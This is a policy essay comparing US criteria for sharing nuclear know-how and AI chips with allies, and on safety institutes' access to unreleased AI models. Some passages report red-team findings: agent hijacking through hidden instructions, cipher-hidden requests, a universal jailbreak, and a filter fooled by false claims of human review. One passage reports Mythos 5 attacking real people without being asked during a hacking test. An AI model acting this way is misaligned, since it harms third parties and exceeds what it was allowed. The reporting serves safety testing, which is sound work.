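The 1958 amendment that reopened nuclear sharing with Britain also required an ally to be making a material contribution to the common defence. Most NATO members could claim to meet that condition, so the other one, "substantial progress", set Britain apart.

In its report on the bill, the congressional committee on atomic energy explained that the phrase meant a country had to be able to make a variety of weapons by itself, and to have the laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff to do it. Knowing the theory of bomb design or having tested a few bombs was not enough. The condition let the United States help an existing nuclear power without creating a new one. American designs would save Britain time and money, but the same designs might have allowed Italy or West Germany to build a bomb it could not otherwise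 have made.

### France, from exclusion to covert help

France tested its first nuclear bomb in the Algerian desert on 13 February 1960. A single test fell well short of the committee's standard, but by the mid-1960s France had bombers carrying its own nuclear weapons and a much stronger claim to have made substantial progress.

By then, Lyndon Johnson's administration had issued National Security Action Memorandum 294 (April 1964), which barred government departments from helping France develop nuclear warheads or delivery systems. The ban covered exchanges between governments, equipment sales and dealings between private companies where the help was likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French programme.

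Officials therefore had to estimate how much each sale would help France's nuclear weapons program, which was harder than checking an item against a list. A powerful computer could forecast the weather or simulate a warhead, and in the mid-1960s Washington held up sales of large American computers to the French atomic energy commission. Yet the United States had already agreed to sell France a dozen tanker aircraft, which refuelled its nuclear bombers in flight.

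The memorandum tied the ban to French policy at the time. In January 1963 President Charles de Gaulle had turned down an American offer of Polaris missiles, which Britain had accepted, agreeing to assign the missiles to NATO. Later that year he refused to join the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Britain and France both had working bombs, and Johnson's officials helped the ally that would fit its weapons into NATO's plans.

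Richard Nixon was more willing to accept an independent French force. In *The Covert French Connection*, a 1989 article in *Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that from the early 1970s French scientists described their plans to American officials, who told them whether they were on the right track. The participants called this "negative guidance". The Americans avoided handing over designs, which helped the administration avoid the legal limits on sharing Restricted Data.

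Ullman relied heavily on interviews with officials, but records that the US government has since released support his account. In a 1973 conversation, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained the method to the French defence minister. The legal distinction behind it was thin, because a scientist who learns that a design won't work avoids a failed test, whether or not anyone has shown her a better design. France's formal status had not changed, so a historian who read only the published agreements would have missed the help.

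### The list for civil nuclear know-how

The United States keeps a separate list of countries for sharing knowledge about civil nuclear power, under a regulation called Part 810. American companies may send most reactor technology and assistance to listed countries without asking first, but they need the Energy Secretary's approval for each transfer to other countries. The law requires the activity to be "non-inimical" to American interests, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025).

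In practice the U.S. Department of Energy mainly considers whether the country has a "123 Agreement" with the United States, its record on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and how much nuclear trade the two countries do. In a 123 Agreement, named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the partner promises to use what it receives only for peaceful purposes and to get American consent before passing nuclear material to anyone else.

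A country doesn't need any nuclear industry to qualify. The Energy Secretary added Singapore and the Philippines in September 2025, although neither operates a nuclear power station. In April 2026 he added Thailand, which brought the total to 51 destinations, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026). Companies still have to report what they send.

An agreement doesn't guarantee a place on the list. An earlier article in the National Law Review points out that Russia, India and China all had 123 Agreements when the department revised Part 810 in 2015, but it kept all three under case-by-case review. In such reviews, the department also considers whether the country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Israel, which has not joined the treaty and has no 123 Agreement in force, is not on the list.

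Even for the most trusted countries, technology for enriching uranium, reprocessing used fuel or producing heavy water always needs specific approval, because these processes can supply material for a bomb. An American company can help a Japanese firm with an ordinary power reactor under the general permission, but it has to apply before helping the same firm with enrichment.

### The AUKUS exemptions of 2024

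AUKUS is a security partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States formed in 2021, mainly to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. The three countries also wanted to develop other military technology together, but American export licensing slowed this. In December 2023 Congress told the State Department, which licenses arms exports, to exempt Australia and Britain from most of these licences once it found their export controls comparable to America's.

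The department did not make that finding at its first deadline, in April 2024, but did so in August, and the exemption took effect on 1 September. By then Australia had passed a law requiring a permit to share controlled technology with many foreigners, even inside Australia, with exceptions for British and American recipients. BIS had already removed most of its own licence requirements for Australia and Britain in April.

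The State Department's exemption covers only companies, universities and agencies that the governments have approved as authorised users, and it excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies. A British engineering firm that hasn't been approved still needs a licence to receive drawings that an approved firm can receive without one.

Australia has never had nuclear weapons, so under the 1958 test it would have had no claim to American warhead designs. AUKUS gives it submarine reactor technology, which is also closely guarded. Australia's inexperience in building reactors is a reason for the sharing, and Washington's main concern is whether Australia can protect what it receives. But having comparable export controls is not enough to get the exemption either. Congress offered it only to AUKUS members, so Japan could not have qualified by applying, however strict its controls.

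### The three tiers of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. It also controlled some model weights.

Lawyers and journalists described the result as three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. The third contained China and other countries under an American arms embargo, along with Macau. Every other country fell into the second tier, including Israel, Singapore, India and several NATO members.

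Companies could ship chips fairly freely to the first tier. The rule limited each second-tier country to a total of roughly 50,000 advanced chips between 2025 and 2027, though trusted buyers had ways to get more. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that a first-tier company could apply for "universal" status if it met high security standards. With that status, it could build data centres in many countries without a licence for each shipment, but it had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any single second-tier country.

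These limits were meant to keep the largest data centres, and the models that companies train in them, in countries the US government trusted. But the tiers divided the European Union, with ten members in the first tier and the rest, including Poland and Portugal, in the second. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that industry and American allies protested. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

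### The rule of November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally abolished the tiers and restored an older system in which BIS sorts countries into overlapping groups. Country Group A contains mostly friendly countries. Its first four columns follow the membership of international bodies that coordinate export controls. Column A:1, for example, lists most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civil and military uses. The United States decides for itself which countries to put in columns A:5 and A:6, which don't correspond to any such body. Group D contains countries of concern, and column D:5 lists those under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

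China faces the strictest treatment. BIS presumes it will refuse licences for advanced chips, except for certain less powerful ones, which it reviews case by case, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS created that exception in January 2026. Two of its conditions, published in the Federal Register, are that a seller may ship no more than half as much of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to US customers, and that the buyer must screen its users so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.

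A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by opening an office elsewhere. BIS reminded exporters in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The November rule extended this approach to rented computing power. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China or other places under the same restrictions.

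The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines the number of chips with their speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 223 of the newer B300, would exceed it. Under the 2025 rule, a single customer could have received more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

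The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS said these countries posed an unacceptable risk of diversion, meaning chips sent there might end up with banned users. The four Asian countries had become some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as controls on China tightened, and Chinese companies rented many of those chips. BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how much its government cooperates on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026).

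American companies operating in the five countries don't need these licences, though their suppliers must send BIS a monthly report. If a Singaporean company and an American one rented space in the same building in Singapore, only the Singaporean company's supplier would need a licence for its chips. BIS evidently trusts a company more when its parent company is under American jurisdiction.

The American government let companies send civil nuclear know-how to four of the five countries without asking first, even though it worried about sending them chips. Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore were all on the Part 810 list in January 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Appendix A to Part 810*, and Thailand joined them in April. The two policies may still be consistent, because inspectors can visit a reactor that stays in one place for decades, whereas a smuggler can move a crate of chips in a day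 and a foreign customer can use chips remotely.

The rule also distinguishes between chip designers by location, to stop Chinese firms from having their own advanced chips made abroad under another company's name. Factories that make or package certain advanced chips need a licence to transfer them unless the designer is "authorised" or "approved". A designer can be authorised only if its headquarters are in Taiwan or in a country in A:1 or A:5. Designers from elsewhere need individual approval. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel as a country whose designers will be affected immediately unless they already have that approval.

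Parts of the government also compete to shape such lists. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign of disagreement between departments. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

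### Six countries under five lists

The table shows how the same six countries fare under each set of rules. For the 1958 test, it gives each country's position when the law passed and includes later events where they matter.

| Country | Weapon designs, 1958 | Civil nuclear know-how, Part 810 | AUKUS exemption, 2024 | Chip tiers, January 2025 | Chip rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
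| Britain | Qualified: made several types of bomb itself | Listed: has a cooperation agreement and a long nuclear trade | Exempt for approved users: a member with comparable controls | First tier: named partner | No country-based licence; designers can be authorised because Britain is in A:1 and A:5 |
| France | Excluded: no bomb until 1960, then American policy opposed its programme | Listed: covered by the US agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear body | Not exempt: not a member | First tier: named partner | Same as Britain, for the same reason |
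| Japan | Excluded: no nuclear weapons | Listed: has a cooperation agreement and a large nuclear industry | Not exempt: not a member | First tier: named partner | Same as Britain, for the same reason |
| Israel | Excluded: no weapons then, and none acknowledged since | Not listed: no cooperation agreement in force and outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not exempt: not a member | Second tier: not a named partner | No country-based licence because it is in A:6; designers need individual approval because it is outside A:1 and A:5 |
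| Singapore | Excluded: not yet independent, and no weapons since | Listed since 2025: a new cooperation agreement | Not exempt: not a member | Second tier: not a named partner | Licence reviewed case by case: risk of diversion; designers need individual approval |
| China | Excluded: a rival, although it has had the bomb since 1964 | Not listed: has an agreement, but Washington reviews each transfer | Not exempt: not a member, and under an arms embargo | Third tier: arms embargo | Licence presumed refused, except for some weaker chips: arms embargo |

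The control on data centres applies in addition to the last column. A data centre in London or Tokyo can also trigger it by renting too much computing power to Chinese companies.

### What the criteria reward

The 1958 test favored allies that already had nuclear capability. This made some sense because the United States wanted to stop the bomb from spreading, and an ally that already had it would learn less. A similar test would make less sense for frontier models, because limiting access to countries that could build their own would exclude the allies with the most to gain. None of the later lists uses this criterion, though a country with a strong AI industry still has more to offer in return for access.

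Anyone can check a country's treaty ties, and they usually come with written promises. Part 810 depends heavily on such ties, and AUKUS membership was a condition of the 2024 exemptions. But treaty ties change slowly, and a government may sign a treaty for reasons that have little to do with the technology. Israel and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration only days before the new chip rule imposed additional requirements on their companies.

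Control over re-export is a country's ability to stop technology it has received from reaching someone else. This criterion most directly addresses the harm that the American government fears, and a country can meet it without being a nuclear power or a treaty ally. It's also the hardest criterion to judge from outside, because officials need to know how many inspectors a country has, whether its courts convict smugglers and who really owns its data centres.

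The treatment of the United Arab Emirates shows how much discretion this leaves. In July 2026 BIS removed the country from two groups of concern and added it to A:5, although it belongs to none of the four international bodies on which groups A:1 to A:4 are based. The Federal Register's official explanation, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), praises the country's export controls and cites an American export control officer posted there, military cooperation against Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Investment doesn't make chips harder to smuggle, though all of these may be good reasons to favour a partner.

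Despite the UAE's new status, BIS lets only the Emirati government and named companies receive advanced chips without a licence. The permission for government agencies doesn't extend to government-owned companies. Two Emirati AI companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. As with the authorised users under AUKUS, the decision is about particular recipients rather than a whole country. That probably suits AI better, because a data centre can be better or worse guarded than its country's controls would suggest.

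### Locks on warheads

Some knowledge makes a technology safer without making it more powerful, and a government may want even its rivals to have it. During the Cold War, the United States worried about a Soviet officer launching a missile without orders, because the result would be as deadly as a deliberate attack.

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear warhead without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American warheads in Europe, including some held by allied forces. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea at a public arms control conference in Michigan, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear about it. Soviet engineers could learn that such locks were useful without learning how an American warhead worked.

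Later governments were more cautious. In 2007 David Sanger and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that the Clinton administration had declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s. After the September 11 attacks, the United States paid for security equipment and training to protect Pakistan's nuclear weapons but did not share the locks. Pakistani officials were also wary, fearing that an American device might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

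In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asked why the United States had managed to share nuclear safety and security technology with other nuclear powers in some cases but not in others. He concludes that a wish to help is not enough, and that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can explain a simple safety device in general terms, but sharing a complex one takes long contact between the two countries' scientists, because much of the necessary skill isn't written down. That contact creates more chances to reveal secrets.

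Modern locks are a good example, since engineers build them deep into the warhead and can't explain them fully without discussing its design. Ding argues that scientists who already know and trust one another can overcome part of this problem. Scientists at American and Russian weapons laboratories built such relationships in the 1990s and worked together on warhead security. There are few cases, and politics changed along with the technology, so it's hard to separate their effects. Still, the 1962 disclosure came only two months after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that hostility alone doesn't prevent sharing when the idea is simple enough.

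### Which AI safety knowledge could rivals share?

Ben Bucknall and colleagues took up the same problem for AI in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They argue that the danger of cooperating on AI safety depends on the research area. A government should therefore consider each area separately and ask whether the work could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm.

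They find two areas that may be suitable. One is verification, meaning ways for one country to check another's claims about its AI systems, ideally without seeing the systems themselves. An example is a method for confirming that a data centre is not training a very large model. Both sides benefit if the method is sound, and both have reason to examine it for tricks. The second area is shared protocols, such as an agreed procedure for reporting an accident. These conclusions rest on analysis and historical comparison, and no rival governments have yet tested them on a large scale.

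Tests of models for dangerous abilities are riskier to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to include the steps that a weapon-maker would find difficult, so anyone who reads the questions and answers learns which steps those are. Two governments could more safely compare how they choose testers, record results and decide when a model needs more work before release.

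### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first high-level talks on AI safety near San Francisco in 2023 and met again in Switzerland in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation in Switzerland dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap". Even so, in November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

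The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American and Chinese texts describe nearly the same arrangement, except that the American text uses the term "super intelligence" instead of AI.

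The White House did not say which incidents would justify using the channel, what each side would have to disclose or when the channel would open, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

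In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into computers in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to be worth a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

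The dialogue may go further than warnings. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November the two countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would overlap with the agreement Britain and Canada made a month earlier, although theirs also covers what the models can do.

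### Can safety knowledge reveal capability?

Critics of such exchanges object that safety information often reveals capabilities. If Washington warned Beijing that an American model had escaped from its test environment, Chinese officials would learn that an American company had a model able to do so. They might also learn how far ahead the model was and which security weakness it had used. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. In a close race, even a hint about which methods work could save a competitor months.

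Safety research can also improve a product directly. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, partly to make AI systems follow human wishes. The method also helped turn text-prediction programs into useful commercial chatbots. A government that had given it to a rival as safety knowledge would have helped the rival's industry too.

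Supporters can reply that the two governments can give a useful warning without sharing everything about an incident. A hospital under attack needs to know which systems to disconnect and what signs to look for, but not how the model was trained. The attack may also have already revealed what the model can do. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Once that was in the news, a private notice to Beijing would have revealed little more about what the agents could do.

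This reply works best for incidents that cross a border or become public. It is weaker for an accident contained inside a company's laboratory, because a warning might disclose a capability unknown to outsiders. Agreeing on a threshold in advance would help, because officials could then report harm or a serious risk of harm abroad without reporting every surprising test result. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that its survival will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

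## Giving an allied safety institute access to unreleased models

An allied safety institute asks for access to models before their release, often with the safeguards turned off. This is much more than the incident warnings the United States and China are discussing. UK AISI has tested unreleased American models since 2024, but the White House request of September 2026 put that access in doubt.

### How an institute gets access

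Two governments usually begin with a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what they intend to do together. It lets their institutes compare methods and exchange results, but neither government can hand over a model that belongs to a private company. Each institute therefore needs a separate agreement with each developer.

In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. It planned to work with UK AISI on feedback to the companies. UK AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that Parliament would have to legislate to change this. At the November 2023 summit, leading developers backed government testing before release, but Politico reported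 the following April that most of the biggest developers had not yet allowed it.

Staff on both sides then settle the technical details. The testers normally get remote access rather than a copy of the weights. They keep many of their test questions secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to answer them.

An institute usually wants at least two versions of the model. Testers can check whether they can break the safeguards on one, and use another without safeguards to measure what the model would do for someone who had already broken them.

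Testers also need enough time. In December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A tester with five days of access could run only two such attempts in sequence, and would need a larger computing allowance to run several at once.

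A test can also become outdated before the model is released, because developers keep training. Earlier in 2026, UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the first version completed the attack in three out of ten attempts and the newer one in six. Anthropic gave its partners the newer version, so the first result alone would have understated how well their model could carry out the attack.

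The developer and the institute have to agree on who sees the findings. Testers normally tell the developer first so that it can fix the faults. The developer may then ask the institute to omit trade secrets, or details that would help an attacker, from the public report. This is reasonable, but it gives the developer some influence over what the public learns about its product.

### The memorandum of April 2024

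Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, signed the memorandum between their countries' safety institutes on 1 April 2024. The institutes planned to develop a common approach to testing, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore staff exchanges. The two governments also said they would share technical safety research and information about AI models' capabilities and risks.

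The memorandum states intentions and creates no legal duties. It doesn't oblige any developer to provide a model, since no developer signed it. The only joint test it mentions is of a publicly available model, so it doesn't promise either institute access to unreleased ones. It also doesn't stop either government from testing first or asking a company to make the other wait. When the White House asked for Britain to be made to wait in 2026, Britain could complain that the request went against the spirit of the partnership, but not that it broke a promise.

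The two governments restated their plans in a wider technology agreement, signed in September 2025 during Trump's state visit to Britain. It called for the institutes to work together on measuring AI models and to exchange staff. That December, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the wider agreement because of trade disputes. The institutes could still work together under their own memorandum, but the episode showed that disputes over food standards or taxes can affect an arrangement about testing.

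### What the joint tests found

In June 2024 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed its results to the American institute under the memorandum. Later that year the two institutes tested an upgraded version of the model for its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, calls this a joint pre-deployment test. The American team also tried publicly available jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and in most cases they worked. The institutes published their report four weeks after Anthropic had released the upgraded model.

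In December 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. It solved 45 per cent of 40 public hacking challenges, including three cryptography problems that none of the comparison models solved. The best comparison model solved 35 per cent of the challenges.

The work became more adversarial in 2025. That January the American institute published research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while doing a job for its user. The testers attacked the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was public by then, in simulated workplaces and bank accounts. The strongest known attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, but a new one that the institute developed with help from UK AISI succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Repeating a set of attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent.

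OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with the institutes in September 2025. OpenAI had given CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a program that operates a web browser and other software for its user, so that CAISI could learn how it was built. After the launch in July, CAISI's testers found two security flaws in it. OpenAI's other defences seemed to make the flaws useless to an attacker, but by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, the testers could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

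From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, versions of the models that didn't refuse requests, and its internal rules on what to block. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software, retrained some filters and adjusted how it enforced its rules.

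Both institutes tested successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate AI filters that check requests and answers for dangerous material. Testers found that a filter would let through a request that falsely claimed a human had already reviewed it. They hid other requests in ciphers. They also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for a wide range of dangerous questions, and Anthropic redesigned its system of safeguards in response.

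These accounts come from the developers, who chose which faults to disclose, but a company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own product, and the fixes were specific. It's harder to tell whether the British testers found anything that American testers would have missed, because the institutes often worked on different problems. OpenAI, for example, had CAISI attack the agent's computer security while UK AISI attacked its safeguards on biology. This suggests a more modest benefit, that two institutes can test more than one can in the weeks before a launch.

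### The international network

In November 2024, safety institutes and government offices met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. For their first joint exercise, they tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that anyone could download, to see whether institutes in different countries would get the same results from the same test. They found that small differences in set-up could change the scores.

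Membership in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives an institute no right to unreleased models. A member can learn how other institutes test models, but it still has to reach its own agreement with each developer. The members adopted the network's current name in December 2025, dropping the word "safety" from the old one, and Britain became its coordinator.

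China is not a member, although it attended the 2023 summit in Britain and signed the declaration there. In February 2025 Chinese institutions launched their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association.

Western institutes can test many Chinese models because the developers release the weights. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute therefore has more reliable access to the best open Chinese models than to the best American ones, which a company or the White House can withhold.

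### The memorandum and the 1958 agreement

The Mutual Defence Agreement of 1958 gives Britain much firmer rights to American nuclear knowledge than the memorandum gives it to AI models.

| Term | Mutual Defence Agreement, 1958 | Memorandum between the institutes, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on both governments, and rests on an Act of Congress | States intentions, and binds neither government nor any developer |
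| Duration | No part has an expiry date since the 2024 amendment | Either government can stop cooperating when it likes |
| Onward sharing | Neither country may pass on what it receives without the other's consent | Depends largely on what each developer's agreement allows |
| What each side gives | Weapon designs, reactor technology and nuclear material, in both directions | Test methods, results, research and possibly staff |

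The difference comes partly from ownership. In 1958 each government controlled what it was offering and could promise to deliver it. The two governments that signed the memorandum control their tests and staff, but the models belong to companies that did not sign it. A stronger agreement would need the developers to take part, or at least a promise from the US government not to obstruct them.

Britain also has less to trade than it did in 1958. It has no leading AI developer, so it mainly offers skilled testing.

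### UK AISI's access during 2026

| Date | Model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | UK AISI tests it on a simulated company network, and tries a newer version by May |
| Before 9 June | Fable 5 | UK AISI helps to test the safeguards before launch |
| 16 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The press reports that Washington won't exempt G7 allies from its export order |
| July | Mythos 5 | UK AISI tests the model after its release, and a security incident follows |
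| By early September | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI tests it before public release |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic releases it to US organisations only, and UK AISI gets no access |
| 24 September | New OpenAI and Anthropic models | Politico reports that the White House wants US agencies to test first |
| 11 and 12 October | Latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | The Telegraph reports a reversal, and a British minister says tests are under way |
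| 9 November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic releases them after UK AISI has tested the underlying model |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI publishes its Zero Energy results; it is unclear whether it tested GPT-6.2 before release |

The refusal in June concerned customers more than testers. Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, asked at the G7 summit in Evian, France, for British citizens and companies to be exempted from the export order. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post story in which an unnamed American official called such an exemption "completely illogical". This evidence is second-hand. The position didn't last, because the Commerce Department eased the order ten days later.

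UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July. That month, during a hacking test, the model tried without being asked to carry out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the incident in which the model often concluded, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

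Anthropic left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, quotes a letter about this from Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

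Anthropic therefore left out other countries as well as Britain. It did use an outside tester, the American non-profit METR, for some of its safety checks, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). The card also describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, which went on general release that day with stricter safeguards. UK AISI could have used Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but the safeguards would have blocked much of the hacking and biology work that the institute wanted to measure.

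Anthropic gave UK AISI no explanation, according to Bloomberg. But in its launch announcement, which Stan quotes, the company said it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This suggests that the U.S. government already had a say in who could use Mythos 5.1 three weeks before Politico reported a request from the White House.

### The White House request

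The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to review new models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried. OpenAI declined to comment.

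De Zoete's letter said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. This is consistent with the official's account if American agencies finished their tests before UK AISI began, because the claimed policy concerns the order in which governments test a model. Neither government has published the dates of its tests, which would show whether this happened.

There are other reasons to doubt that the policy was settled. Bloomberg described the request as a change. The executive order that set up the American preview dates only from 2 June 2026, so any formal policy would have been less than four months old. It would also be odd for the White House to ask companies for something they were already doing with every model. Officials may have been describing a preference they had applied unevenly. Britain got Astra before the public did, but did not get Mythos 5.1 even after its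 launch.

Part of the confusion may have come from inside the American government. The request to hold models back from Britain came from a White House office, but developers' usual contact is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls the center, which the department had renamed CAISSI by October, the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing.

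The Commerce Department and the White House had been trying to share control of CAISI for months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that in about April the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and another White House official to help manage CAISI. In October the White House planned to bring in three of CAISI's senior staff because coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly. An ally negotiating access in 2026 could therefore get different answers from CAISI and the White House.

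### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request. The Straits Times adds that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech the next day that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Press reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the White House request, so his example didn't prove that access to their models had resumed.

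Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph. NDTV Profit reports that he partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had been able to talk to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked him how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident that UK AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models.

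Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories and may not match what happened at UK AISI. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since 1 September, and ministers never confirmed that it had lost access more widely.

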